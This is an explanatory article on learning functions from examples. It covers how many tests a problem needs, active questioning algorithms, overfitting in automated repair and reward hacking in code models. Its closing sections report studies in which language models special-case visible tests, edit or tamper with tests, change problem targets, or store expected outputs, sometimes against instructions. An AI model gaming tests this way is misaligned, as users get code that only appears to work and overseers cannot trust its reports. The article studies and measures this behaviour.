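| Function | f(1, 2, 3) = true | f(5, 2, 3) = false | f(1, 2, 5) = false | f(2, 3, 4) = false |
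|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one of the three is the sum of the other two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Increasing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First two add up to no more than the third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row has a 1 in at least one of the first three columns, so three examples reject all five functions.

Luo, Huang and colleagues use tables like this to find how many tests a problem needs in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025). They calculate the table's *rank*, the largest number of columns such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 4. Adding f(1, 1, 3) = false would not increase it. Only "first is 1" and "first two add up to no more than the third" fail that example, so its column is the third column minus the fourth.

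The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed. Some set of columns, equal in number to the rank, can produce all the others through weighted sums. A program that passes every test in this set has zeros in those columns, so it must have zeros in all the others too. Every program that fails any test therefore fails at least one in the set. Fewer tests may be enough. In the example, the fourth column only helps to tell "increasing" apart from the two functions that share a row pattern.

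Luo and colleagues applied this to wrong submissions from programming contests. They removed problems with a rank below five and programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, which left out the easiest cases. The rank was below 20 for most of the remaining problems, but close to 30 for some. Rejecting every remaining wrong program for a problem required no more official tests than the problem's rank.

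From a larger collection of wrong programs, Luo and colleagues selected a small, varied set for each of 877 problems and measured how many of these programs model-written tests rejected. The best combination of model and method rejected 63%. On a sample of 100 problems, one of the leading methods rejected nearly all wrong programs in the full collection, but only a little over half of the selected ones. Most wrong programs contain common mistakes that almost any reasonable tests will catch, so the method scored high on the full collection despite its failures on rare mistakes.

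A user with a new function can't build such a table, because it requires the correct outputs and programs known to be wrong. But a model can write many candidate functions, and a computer can find inputs on which their outputs differ before anyone knows which one is right.

### Asking about the most useful input

Chan and Cotterell turned this idea into an algorithm. It begins with one or more examples from the user and proceeds as follows:

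1. Draw a sample of inputs of the kind the user cares about. In the experiments, a language model wrote 64 of them.
2. Have the model write 64 programs that are meant to fit the examples, and drop those that don't.
3. Run the remaining programs on all the sampled inputs, and put programs with identical outputs in the same group. A group's probability is its share of the total weight, and at the start all programs have equal weight.
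4. For each sampled input, calculate how much the answer would be expected to reveal, and ask the user for the output on the best one.
5. Drop every program that gives a different output, and rescale the remaining probabilities.
6. Stop when one group has more than half of the probability, and return a program from it. Otherwise go back to step 4.

If too few programs remain, the model writes new ones with the latest answers in its prompt. These answers make some programs more likely than they were under the original prompt. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each new program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one.

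The calculation in step 4 is simple because the programs always give the same output for the same input. If the surviving programs assign probability p(y) to output y on some input, the expected information from asking about it is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

This is zero when all the programs agree, and one bit when half of the probability is on each of two answers. Suppose that four groups remain after the three original examples of the three-integer task:

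| Group | Probability | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 40% | true | true | true | false |
| First two add up to no more than the third | 30% | true | true | false | true |
| Third is the sum of the first two | 20% | true | false | false | true |
| First is 1 | 10% | true | true | false | false |
| Expected information | | 0 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.97 bits | 1 bit |

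The algorithm asks about 2, 2, 4, and the user answers true. This rules out "increasing" and "first is 1". The probability of "first two add up to no more than the third" rises to 60% and that of the correct function to 40%. One group now has a majority, so the algorithm stops and returns the wrong function. Another question, about 1, 2, 5, would have shown that this function was wrong.

Chan and Cotterell prove that the exact version of the algorithm returns the wrong group if and only if a group with a higher starting probability than the target's group agrees with every answer. If the starting probabilities of the last two groups had been swapped, the same question would have led to the correct function.

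They also prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the target's group starts with probability 1/64 and every answer carries at least one bit, meaning that no possible answer ever has a probability above one half. Each answer then at least doubles the probability of the target's group. Five answers take it from 1/64 to 1/2, which is not yet a majority, and the sixth takes it past one half. In general, if the group starts with probability p and each answer carries at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

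⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With answers that carry only half a bit, the limit for the same group is 11.

Unlike the formula for random examples, this one doesn't include the error rate. The algorithm still needs a large sample of inputs to guarantee a low error rate, but the user has to supply outputs for only a few of them. With 64 sampled inputs and a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, a program with a prior probability of 1/64 that agrees with the target on the whole sample has an error rate of at most 11%. The user might need to give only six answers for the algorithm to find that program.

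### What the choice of input gained in practice

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC with the function names hidden. They compared it with the benchmark's own method, in which the model decides which inputs to ask about and when to stop. They also ran a version of their algorithm that chooses the question in step 4 at random. Each run in the table started with one example and could use up to 30.

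| Model | Correct: model decides | Correct: random input | Correct: best input | Examples: model decides | Examples: random input | Examples: best input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 19.0 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 20.0% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 19.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 35.3% | 33.5% | 11.1 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
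| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% | 24.3% | 24.1% | 13.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |

The algorithm was more accurate than the model's own method for every model except Ministral, whose accuracy fell. The largest gain was 22 percentage points, from 11% to 33%, for Olmo 3 when it started with ten examples. The largest reduction in examples used was 10.5, for Qwen2.5 7B when it started with one. The algorithm achieved these gains even though only the benchmark's method could submit functions to the checker and receive counterexamples.

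Very little of the gain in accuracy came from choosing the best input. Random inputs led to about the same accuracy and required roughly one more example per function. The best inputs did carry more information, at least 0.70 to 0.99 bits on average compared with 0.34 to 0.52 for random ones. But runs that returned a program had used only two or three examples, including the one they started with, so better inputs could not reduce that number by much. The average numbers of examples in the table are much higher because runs that found no suitable program appear to count as having used all 30.

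Sampling many programs doesn't explain the whole gain either. When the models wrote 112 programs, about as many as the algorithm used, and returned one from the largest group without asking any questions, Qwen2.5 32B was correct on 22% of the functions and Olmo 3 on 16%. So the answers to the questions helped, even when the inputs were random.

The main obstacle was the programs the models wrote. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, no program fitted all the answers. Another 34% to 63% of runs ended with a wrong program. Among runs in which a group reached a majority, the returned program was correct only 28% to 48% of the time. If the probabilities had been well calibrated, the returned program would have been in the target's group more than half the time. Because the models were overconfident, the algorithm often stopped after one or two questions, as in the three-integer example.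 Some of the wrong programs may have agreed with the target on all 64 sampled inputs and failed only on a rare input that the checker found.

Accuracy rose with the number of programs written, and was still rising at 256 programs per function in a smaller test. A larger sample of inputs made the groups finer, so the algorithm chose the target's group less often but was more likely to be right when it did. A user who doesn't trust the probabilities can keep answering until only one group is left.

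### Confirming an example instead of writing one

Judging a proposed output may take less effort than working one out. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built TiCoder, a tool that shows the user complete examples to accept or reject. The model starts from a description in words and writes several candidate functions and, separately, several tests. An earlier paper on the tool, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), explains that the model receives a prompt containing the description and a function with an empty body, then completes a test for that function.

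TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and scores each test by how evenly it divides them into those that pass and those that fail. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. A test that five of ten candidates pass scores 1, and one that nine pass scores 0.11. The user sees the test with the highest score and replies that it is right, that it is wrong, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input. TiCoder then discards the candidates that conflict with the reply.

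One of the paper's examples is a request for a function that checks whether a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which leaves unclear whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. TiCoder proposes that the function should return true for this string. The user wants exactly two sequences and rejects the proposal, so TiCoder discards all the candidates that accept the string. The question was therefore useful even though the proposed output was wrong. In a similar case in *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for the elements that two lists share and, by rejecting a proposed example, makes clear that the result should contain no repeats.

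Rejecting an output rules out fewer candidate programs when many outputs are possible. If four groups of candidates return 1, 2, 3 and 4 for some input, rejecting the output 1 leaves three groups, while giving the correct output leaves one. TiCoder therefore has a second mode in which a user who rejects a test can supply the right output.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with four models on MBPP and HumanEval, using the reference solution to answer in place of a user. Within five answers, pass@1 rose by about 46 percentage points on average. A real user would make some mistakes, and accepting a wrong output would discard the correct candidates. No answer can help if the model never wrote a correct candidate.

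In a study of TiCoder, 15 programmers judged the model's code correctly about twice as often with it as without it, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small, and because its participants could read code, it doesn't show how well people who can't program would judge the proposed examples.

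## How often repairs pass the examples and fail elsewhere

A repair loop stops when the function passes every visible example, whether or not it is right on other inputs. Suppose a user wants the median of three numbers, which is the middle one in order of size, and a model writes this function:

```
def med(a, b, c):
    if a <= b <= c: return b
    if b <= a <= c: return a
    return c
```

The function works unless c is the smallest number, in which case it returns c. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and c is the smallest in two of them. The user's examples are med(2, 5, 8) = 5, med(8, 2, 5) = 5 and med(8, 5, 2) = 5. It passes the first two but returns 2 on the third.

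### Four wrong repairs

Each of these repairs passes all three examples:

| Form of overfitting | Change to the code | An input it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Add `if (a, b, c) == (8, 5, 2): return 5` at the top | med(9, 6, 1) gives 1 instead of 6 |
| Repairing one branch only | Change the first condition to `a <= b <= c or c <= b <= a` | med(5, 8, 2) gives 2 instead of 5 |
| A plausible but wrong rule | Replace the whole body with `return (a + b + c) / 3` | med(1, 2, 9) gives 4 instead of 2 |
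| Breaking something that worked | Add `if c < b: return b` at the top | med(2, 8, 5) gives 8 instead of 5 |

The one-branch repair is an improvement because it leaves only one of the six orders wrong. Returning the average passes the examples because 5 is halfway between 2 and 8, so the average and the median are the same in every example. Adding `if c < b: return b` corrects one order and breaks another, so the function is wrong as often as before. A correct repair would sort the numbers and return the second.

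Models make the same mistakes in real programs. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, describe a Java program that mishandled missing values in two places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected only one. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a repair that broke working code. The program decoded messages from devices that report their position, and it needed one check that enough bytes remained before reading a status code. The model added six checks. One of them could make the program skip reading the device's time without moving past the bytes that held it, so the program then read part of the time as the status. No test included such a message, so all the tests passed.

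*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, checks for special-casing by looking for constants that appear in both the code and the tests, and by slightly changing any input that the code handles as a special case. Changing 8, 5, 2 to 9, 5, 2 would expose the special-cased median function. It would not expose the one-branch repair or the repair that breaks another order, because both correctly return 5 for the new input.

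### What the percentages measure

Three measures of how well repairs hold up are easy to confuse:

- The *overall failure rate* is the share of all functions passing the visible examples that fail the hidden tests.
- The *failure rate among repaired functions* counts only functions that failed a visible example at first and passed after repair.
- The *net gain* is the number of functions that repair made correct, minus the number that were correct before and wrong afterwards.

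Suppose a model writes 100 functions. Sixty pass the visible examples immediately, and 54 of those are correct. Repair makes ten of the other 40 pass, and five of those ten are correct. The failure rate among functions that pass the examples rises from 10% (6 of 60) to 16% (11 of 70), and the rate among repaired functions is 50%. The user gains five correct functions, provided that repair broke no correct ones, but also gets five more wrong ones that appear to work.

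If the examples are right, a fully correct function passes them and is never repaired. But a function that passes the hidden tests can still fail a visible one, and then fail the hidden tests after repair. Liang and colleagues counted such losses when they compared two kinds of feedback on the same 465 small security-related programs. When the model saw all the failure logs, it repaired 83 programs and broke three. When it saw at most two failures per round, with security failures first, it repaired 80 and broke none, so the net gain was 80 in both cases.

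A model is more likely to damage correct code when it looks for bugs without examples to show that the code already works. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) therefore measures separately how often repeated bug-fixing improves faulty code and how often it damages correct code.

Repair also can't help with a function that is wrong but passes every visible example. On one group of 11 tasks, only 21 of the 110 programs in Liang and colleagues' loop failed a visible example, and the loop repaired four of those 21. A low failure rate among repaired functions therefore wouldn't guarantee a low failure rate overall.

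### Student programs with two sets of tests

Overfitting was a problem for automatic repair before language models. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two repair tools on 998 faulty C programs from a beginners' course. The six assignments had model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set, of six to nine tests, from the assignment's description. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other by analysing the instructor's solution, so that the set exercised every branch of that solution.

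The repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, did not use the description. GenProg deleted pieces of a program or copied them from elsewhere in it, and kept recombining the versions that passed the most tests. TrpAutoRepair tried single random edits. In the main experiment, the tools had access to the instructor's tests but not the generated ones.

Of the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others, GenProg found at least one passing repair for 59.9% and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. The median repair from each tool passed only 75% of the hidden tests, so at least half of each tool's repairs failed at least one hidden test.

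Smith and colleagues also gave the tools only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. Repairs that had to pass more of these tests did better on the hidden ones, though the relationship was not strong. If a program already passed most of its tests, repairing it was at least as likely to make it fail hidden tests it had passed as to make it pass hidden tests it had failed.

The source of the tests had a larger effect than their number. Programs repaired against the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than programs repaired against the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. One student's attempt at the median function shows how this can happen. It handled five of the six possible orders of three numbers correctly and returned nothing for the sixth, so it failed one test in each set. Three of the six generated tests contained repeated numbers,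 and the other three covered only three of the six orders.

In one run, GenProg found a repair that passed all six generated tests but gave wrong answers for two orderings of the numbers that the student's program had handled correctly. The repaired program failed two of the instructor's tests, one more than the original. In another run, GenProg added a line that returned the third number in the case the student had missed. This repair is correct on every input, although Smith and colleagues considered it flawed because it kept the student's checks for equal numbers. Those checks are right because if two of three numbers are equal, the median is that number. Both this repair and the one that made the program worse passed all the generated tests.

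Adding one test that targets the likely fault can catch many more wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues listed possible repairs for code affected by a new software version, and found that 41% of the wrong ones passed a check on typical inputs. When they added one input based on the release note, only 6.5% passed. The improvement was smaller for whole programs that GPT-5.6-luna wrote, with the share of wrong ones that passed falling from 71% to 48%.

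Smith and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overfitting. They stripped each GenProg repair down to the changes it needed to pass the tests, which made no significant difference. They also ran at least three repairs of the same program and returned their most common output. With the instructor's tests, this was no better than a single repair, probably because the repairs tended to make the same mistakes.

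The students' own final programs also overfitted, and the difference between them and the tools' repairs was not statistically significant. The students saw how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but never the tests themselves. Hiding the tests prevents copying the answers, but it doesn't make the tests cover more cases.

### Repairs in whole repositories

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair had only the tests to work from, while a language model can also use a description of what the code should do. Ahmed and colleagues studied repair with such descriptions, using 449 reported problems in Python repositories. Existing systems wrote a *patch* (a change to the code) and a test based on the report. The test was meant to fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

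If the code didn't pass the test, a model used the code, the test and the results of running them to select whether to change the code or the test. This loop ran for up to 15 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues counted a passing patch as overfitted if it failed the project's hidden acceptance tests or broke existing tests.

| Model | Wrong among patches that passed before repair | Wrong among newly passing patches | Wrong among all passing patches after repair |
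|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

With Claude, 220 patches failed their generated tests at first, and repair made only 22 of them pass. Eight of these 22 were correct, but one of the eight had already been correct before repair, so the generated test had wrongly rejected it. Repair also broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five resolved problems out of 449.

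The 25.5% rate applies when someone receives a passing patch without knowing whether it needed repair. If they know that it failed at first and passed after repair, the 63.6% rate applies. The overall rate is much lower because 229 of the 251 passing patches needed no repair.

Only problems on which the first attempt fails reach the repair loop, and these tend to be harder, as with repeated sampling, so neither figure shows that repair caused the faults. To isolate the effect of repair, Ahmed and colleagues would have needed to generate fresh patches for the same 220 problems and check them against the same tests.

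*FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that add features to a program in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests for the new feature passed 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50.4% rate for all stages. If the previous stage had failed, the rate was 24.5%. Difficulty probably explains only part of this drop, since the agent was also building on faulty code and rarely noticed its earlier errors.

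### Hiding the tests and revealing the right ones

Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by hiding the generated test from the model during repair. In one version, they still gave the model other help, including the line that seemed to be at fault, and in another they told it only whether the patch had passed.

| Information given to the model | Claude: newly passing | Claude: correct | GPT-4o: newly passing | GPT-4o: correct |
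|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and other help | 22 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Other help only | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Hiding the test reduced the number of wrong patches that passed, but also the number of correct ones. The share of newly passing patches that were wrong ranged from 57.1% to 72.2%, and hiding the test did not consistently lower it. The differences amount to only a few patches, so they could be due to chance.

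Hiding a test from the model stops it from copying the test's values, but a wrong patch can still pass if the test doesn't exercise the faulty behaviour. The share of changed lines that the tests ran only weakly indicated whether a patch was correct. With Claude, the generated tests ran on average 95% of the changed lines in correct patches and 90% in overfitted ones. A test can run a line without checking its result, and a line can produce the right result on one input and the wrong result on another.

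In a further experiment, the loop used the project's true acceptance tests instead of the generated ones. With Claude, 223 patches then passed, and 13 of them (5.8%) failed existing tests of the repository. With GPT-4o it was 22 of 194 (11.3%). (The paper's text puts the number of problems that Claude resolved in this experiment at 243, but its table has only 210.)

The 5.8% and the 25.5% are not directly comparable, because revealing the acceptance tests left no hidden tests of the new behaviour. The experiment could detect a patch that broke existing behaviour, but not one that special-cased the acceptance tests. It does show that a repair can pass the right tests for a reported problem and still break other parts of the program.

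### From generated tests to a user's examples

Several causes of error in Ahmed and colleagues' study would not affect a user with correct examples. A correct patch can fail a generated test, and repairing the patch to pass that test can introduce an error. The loop could also make a patch pass by changing the test, and in three of Claude's 22 newly passing cases it changed only the test.

The same model wrote both the patch and the test, so a misreading of the report could affect both. Cai and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they asked models to write a repair and extra tests for it. Of 185 faulty tests, nine passed on the model's own repair but failed on the developer's correct version. An example is less likely to match the model's misreading if the user worked out its output independently.

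Repairing a small function that nothing else uses can't break code elsewhere in the program, but it can still make the function fail on inputs it used to handle correctly.

When the tests are a user's own examples, the repaired tasks are still difficult and the tests still cover little, so a repaired function deserves less trust than one that passed on the first attempt. But 63.6% is not a sensible estimate of how often the repaired function will be wrong. The 5.6% to 18.8% that Liang and colleagues found for small programs is a closer comparison. That range also counts programs that passed on the first attempt, so the rate for repaired programs alone could be higher.

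### Repairing against public contest examples

Contest problems are closer to a user's situation because their public examples are correct. Silva and Perera compared DryRUN, which uses no examples, with CodeSIM, which uses the public ones, on 80 such problems. CodeSIM accepts a program that passes the public examples. If a program fails, the model traces it on a failed example and repairs the plan or the code.

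In DryRUN, the model writes a plan and revises it twice before writing the program. It then traces the program on made-up inputs in two rounds, revising the plan and the code after each round regardless of what the trace shows, and finishes with a general review of the code.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. It also includes single attempts without planning or repair.

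| Method | gpt-5-mini, all 80 | gpt-5-mini, 37 hard | gemini-3-flash, all 80 | gemini-3-flash, 37 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, examples in prompt | 40.8% | 20.7% | 60.4% | 41.4% |
| One attempt, no examples | 46.3% | 27.9% | 62.9% | 41.4% |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% | 41.4% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| DryRUN | 67.5% | 53.2% | 69.6% | 49.6% |

On the hard problems, with both models, CodeSIM had the largest share of programs that passed the public examples but failed the hidden tests. Silva and Perera call this share the *overconfidence gap*. They suggest that easy public examples lead CodeSIM to accept flawed programs, and that this may explain why it does no better overall than a method without examples.

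However, a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct programs, because the gap is a share of all problems. Suppose that single attempts at 100 hard problems produce 25 correct programs, 10 that pass only the public examples, and 65 that fail a public example. A repair loop then makes 30 of those 65 pass the public examples, and half of the 30 are correct. The number of correct programs rises to 40, but the gap also grows from 10 to 25, because the other 15 repaired programs pass the public examples and are still wrong.

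With gemini-3-flash, CodeSIM had a larger gap than DryRUN but also solved more of the hard problems, 57.7% compared with 49.6%. With both models, CodeSIM had a larger gap than a single attempt did and solved many more hard problems.

The results for gpt-5-mini fit Silva and Perera's explanation better, since CodeSIM had a larger gap than DryRUN and solved fewer hard problems. But when Silva and Perera added DryRUN's steps one at a time, planning and revising the plan raised gpt-5-mini's score on the hard problems from 27.9% to 48.6%. Two rounds of tracing made-up inputs then added about one point, and the final review added nearly four. Most of DryRUN's advantage over a single attempt therefore came from planning, which a system that runs public examples could also do.

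The comparison between single attempts doesn't isolate the effect of the examples either. When Silva and Perera removed them, they also had a model write a new description of the input and output formats, which may have made the problem clearer. Neither comparison shows that repairing against the examples does harm.

Silva and Perera also found cases where a failed example was too complicated to help the model find the fault. On one problem with large numbers, the model listed the steps of its program without calculating the results, and only repeated what the prompt had already reported, that the output was wrong. DryRUN's made-up inputs were small enough to trace. But Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a much smaller model, had trouble following DryRUN's instructions and solved only 6 of the 18 easy problems, compared with 13 for CodeSIM.

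### What faulty repairs look like

Cai and colleagues inspected repairs by hand because pass rates don't show which kinds of wrong repair are most common. They used 832 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with the developers' corrections and tests. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each made a single attempt, without running any code. The prompts included existing tests, and each asked for a second task besides the repair, such as predicting which lines a test would execute.

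Two people independently compared 812 of the repairs with the developers' versions, and two colleagues helped them settle disagreements. They judged 590 repairs (72.7%) faulty. The table combines the counts for all three models and all three kinds of prompt.

| Fault in the repair | Number |
|---|---|
| Changed code that was not the cause | 271 |
| Changed relevant code but took the wrong approach | 109 |
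| Did not compile | 90 |
| Made only part of the necessary change | 52 |
| Used a wrong condition or boundary | 20 |
| Called an existing function incorrectly | 15 |
| Added unnecessary conditions | 14 |
| Added a narrow rule to suit the failing test | 12 |
| Other | 7 |

About 16% of the faulty repairs, or roughly 97, passed all the developers' tests. If all 222 sound repairs also passed, about 30% of the passing repairs were faulty. This is close to the overall failure rates in Ahmed and colleagues' study, although Cai and colleagues identified faulty repairs by reading them instead of running hidden tests. They judged repairs against the behaviour the developer intended, so the figure depends partly on human judgement.

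Only 12 of the roughly 97 overfitted repairs were classified as narrow rules that suit the failing test. In one, a program that copied a series of data crashed when the series was empty. Claude added a special case for empty series but kept the faulty copying method. The developer replaced that method with one that copied the underlying data properly. Claude's repair dealt only with the failure that the test had exposed, although it contained no stored answer from a test.

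The other overfitted repairs changed the wrong code, corrected only part of the fault, misused a function or got a condition wrong, and the tests did not catch them. Models trained to pass tests may deliberately fit their repairs to the tests more often, but most overfitted repairs in this sample were ordinary programming mistakes.

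## When models learn to satisfy the examples instead of the request

A language model first learns to write code by imitating existing code. Developers then often train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests, so people don't have to judge the attempts. But a function that merely stores the tests' expected outputs gets the same score as a correct one.

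### Rewards from tests

In one common method, the model writes several programs for each problem, say eight. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and its score is that reward minus the average reward of the eight. If two programs pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs score +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the code in programs with positive scores and lowers it for those with negative scores. Real systems add refinements, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

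Suppose a problem is too hard for the model and all eight programs fail. Every score is then zero, and the model learns nothing. But if one of the eight stores the answers to the tests, it scores +0.875 and the other seven score −0.125, so the model learns only to store answers. On an easy problem, where the other seven programs are correct, all eight pass and the one that stores answers gains nothing. Special-casing therefore gains the most on problems the model can't yet solve. It also works on any problem whose tests the model can see, whereas a correct solution to one problem may be little help with the next.

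Special-casing is easiest when there are only a few tests to store. But even hidden tests can reward a wrong function if they are weak. In the three-integer task, hidden tests whose answers were all false would reward a function that always returns false.

### Reward hacking and honest failure

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the intended task. A function that passes the visible examples but fails the hidden tests may be the result of reward hacking, or it may be a real attempt at the task that contains a mistake.

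In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give examples of reward hacking by a small model they had trained, Qwen3-8B. In one task, the visible tests required the output 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. The model's function returned those outputs for those two lists and 0 for every other list.

In another task, the function had to rearrange and reduce the numbers in a list until the first was 1 and neighbouring numbers differed by at most 1, then return the largest. The model's code sorted the list and limited each number to one more than the number before it, but did not change the first number to 1. Every list in the visible examples already contained a 1, so the function passed. For [5, 5], it returns 5 instead of 2. The code contains no stored answers, and its method is right apart from the missing step.

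Hidden tests would reject both functions, so distinguishing them requires reading the code, and even then it can be difficult. Another model had to write a function to find a number's largest divisor other than itself. The visible inputs were 3 and 7, and its function always returned 1. This could have been a bad guess at the rule, but the model wrote in a code comment that it overrode the implementation to make the test pass.

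### From a number game to ordinary functions

Khalifa and colleagues built a training task in which honest mistakes can't be confused with reward hacking. The model has to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with 83 − 96/6 − 10. It returns one file with the problem and its answer and another with the test. The reward depends on whether the returned answer passes the returned test.

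The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem but did not use the results in training. A wrong answer could earn the reward only if the model had changed the problem or the test. On the problem above, one model failed to find a solution and changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

The researchers trained eight open models with three to eight billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack the reward. In a second experiment, models first learned to imitate 15,599 responses from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept only the responses that passed the test, a common way to remove bad ones, but this filter can't remove reward hacking because hacked responses also pass. About 1.2% of the responses, fewer than 200, were hacked.

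This was enough to change what several models learned from the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack in the first experiment, now hacked in 96% of its responses when it ran without randomness and in 85% with it. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never hacked, so the effect depends on the model. When the researchers removed the hacked responses and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

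Three of the trained models were also tested on HumanEval and problems from the programming site LeetCode, to find out whether the behavior carried over to other problems. The models were given up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another model, gpt-5-nano, read each solution together with both sets of tests and flagged code that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed value chosen to pass them. The rate is the share of flagged solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

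On HumanEval, the rate rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%. In the number game, the models had mostly learned to change the test or the problem, but on HumanEval they stored answers, so they had generalized beyond a single method of cheating.

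These rates are less exact than those for the number game. On HumanEval, people agreed with gpt-5-nano's labels 75% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The rate can also rise when fewer of a model's honest solutions pass. If 4 of 100 passing solutions are hacked and training makes 90 of the honest ones fail, the rate becomes 40% without any new hacking. The HumanEval prompt also resembled the training prompt, with both files included and a statement that only passing the test would earn a reward. An ordinary request for a function would probably produce less special-casing.

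Hacking became less common when the researchers lowered the training reward for responses that passed by changing the problem or the test. With the largest penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced hacking in the number game, but the strictest wording reduced the share of problems solved to zero.

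### When a test contradicts the description

Another way to measure reward hacking in finished models is to make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing tasks to contradict the task descriptions. One task was to count the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test required an answer of 3.

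A correct function fails this test, so a model that passes it has followed the test instead of the description. In a second version of each task, the researchers kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so that no ordinary function could pass both. Each version had 103 contest problems and 349 repository tasks. The models could read and edit the tests, although the researchers told them in the prompt not to edit them. They could submit up to ten times.

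With one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. With two contradictory tests, it passed 54% of the repository tasks. OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the single altered test, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited it. Making the tests read-only therefore lowered the pass rate more for Claude Opus 4.1 than it could for a model that special-cases tests. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

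Repair made the problem slightly worse. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on the original repository tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the time when the prompt told them to implement the description and leave the tests alone. When the strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Their scores on the original problems did not change significantly. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study, by contrast, models told not to use the visible tests scored about as well as before. This may be because the tests in that study supplied useful details, while the contradictory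 tests were wrong.

On repository tasks, the strict wording helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the models stop and ask for human help worked better for OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The high rates under the looser prompts may include cases that aren't reward hacking. A test that conflicts with a description may be the more accurate statement of what the user wants, and those prompts did not tell the model how to handle a conflict. The same conflict arises when a user mistypes an example. Asking the model to report any example that conflicts with the description gives it an alternative to writing code that reproduces the mistake.

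### Developers' own figures

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card* that describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic (2025) reported testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on impossible coding tasks, and later corrected some of the published numbers. Zhong and colleagues point out that the card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, doesn't explain how Anthropic built or scored such tasks.

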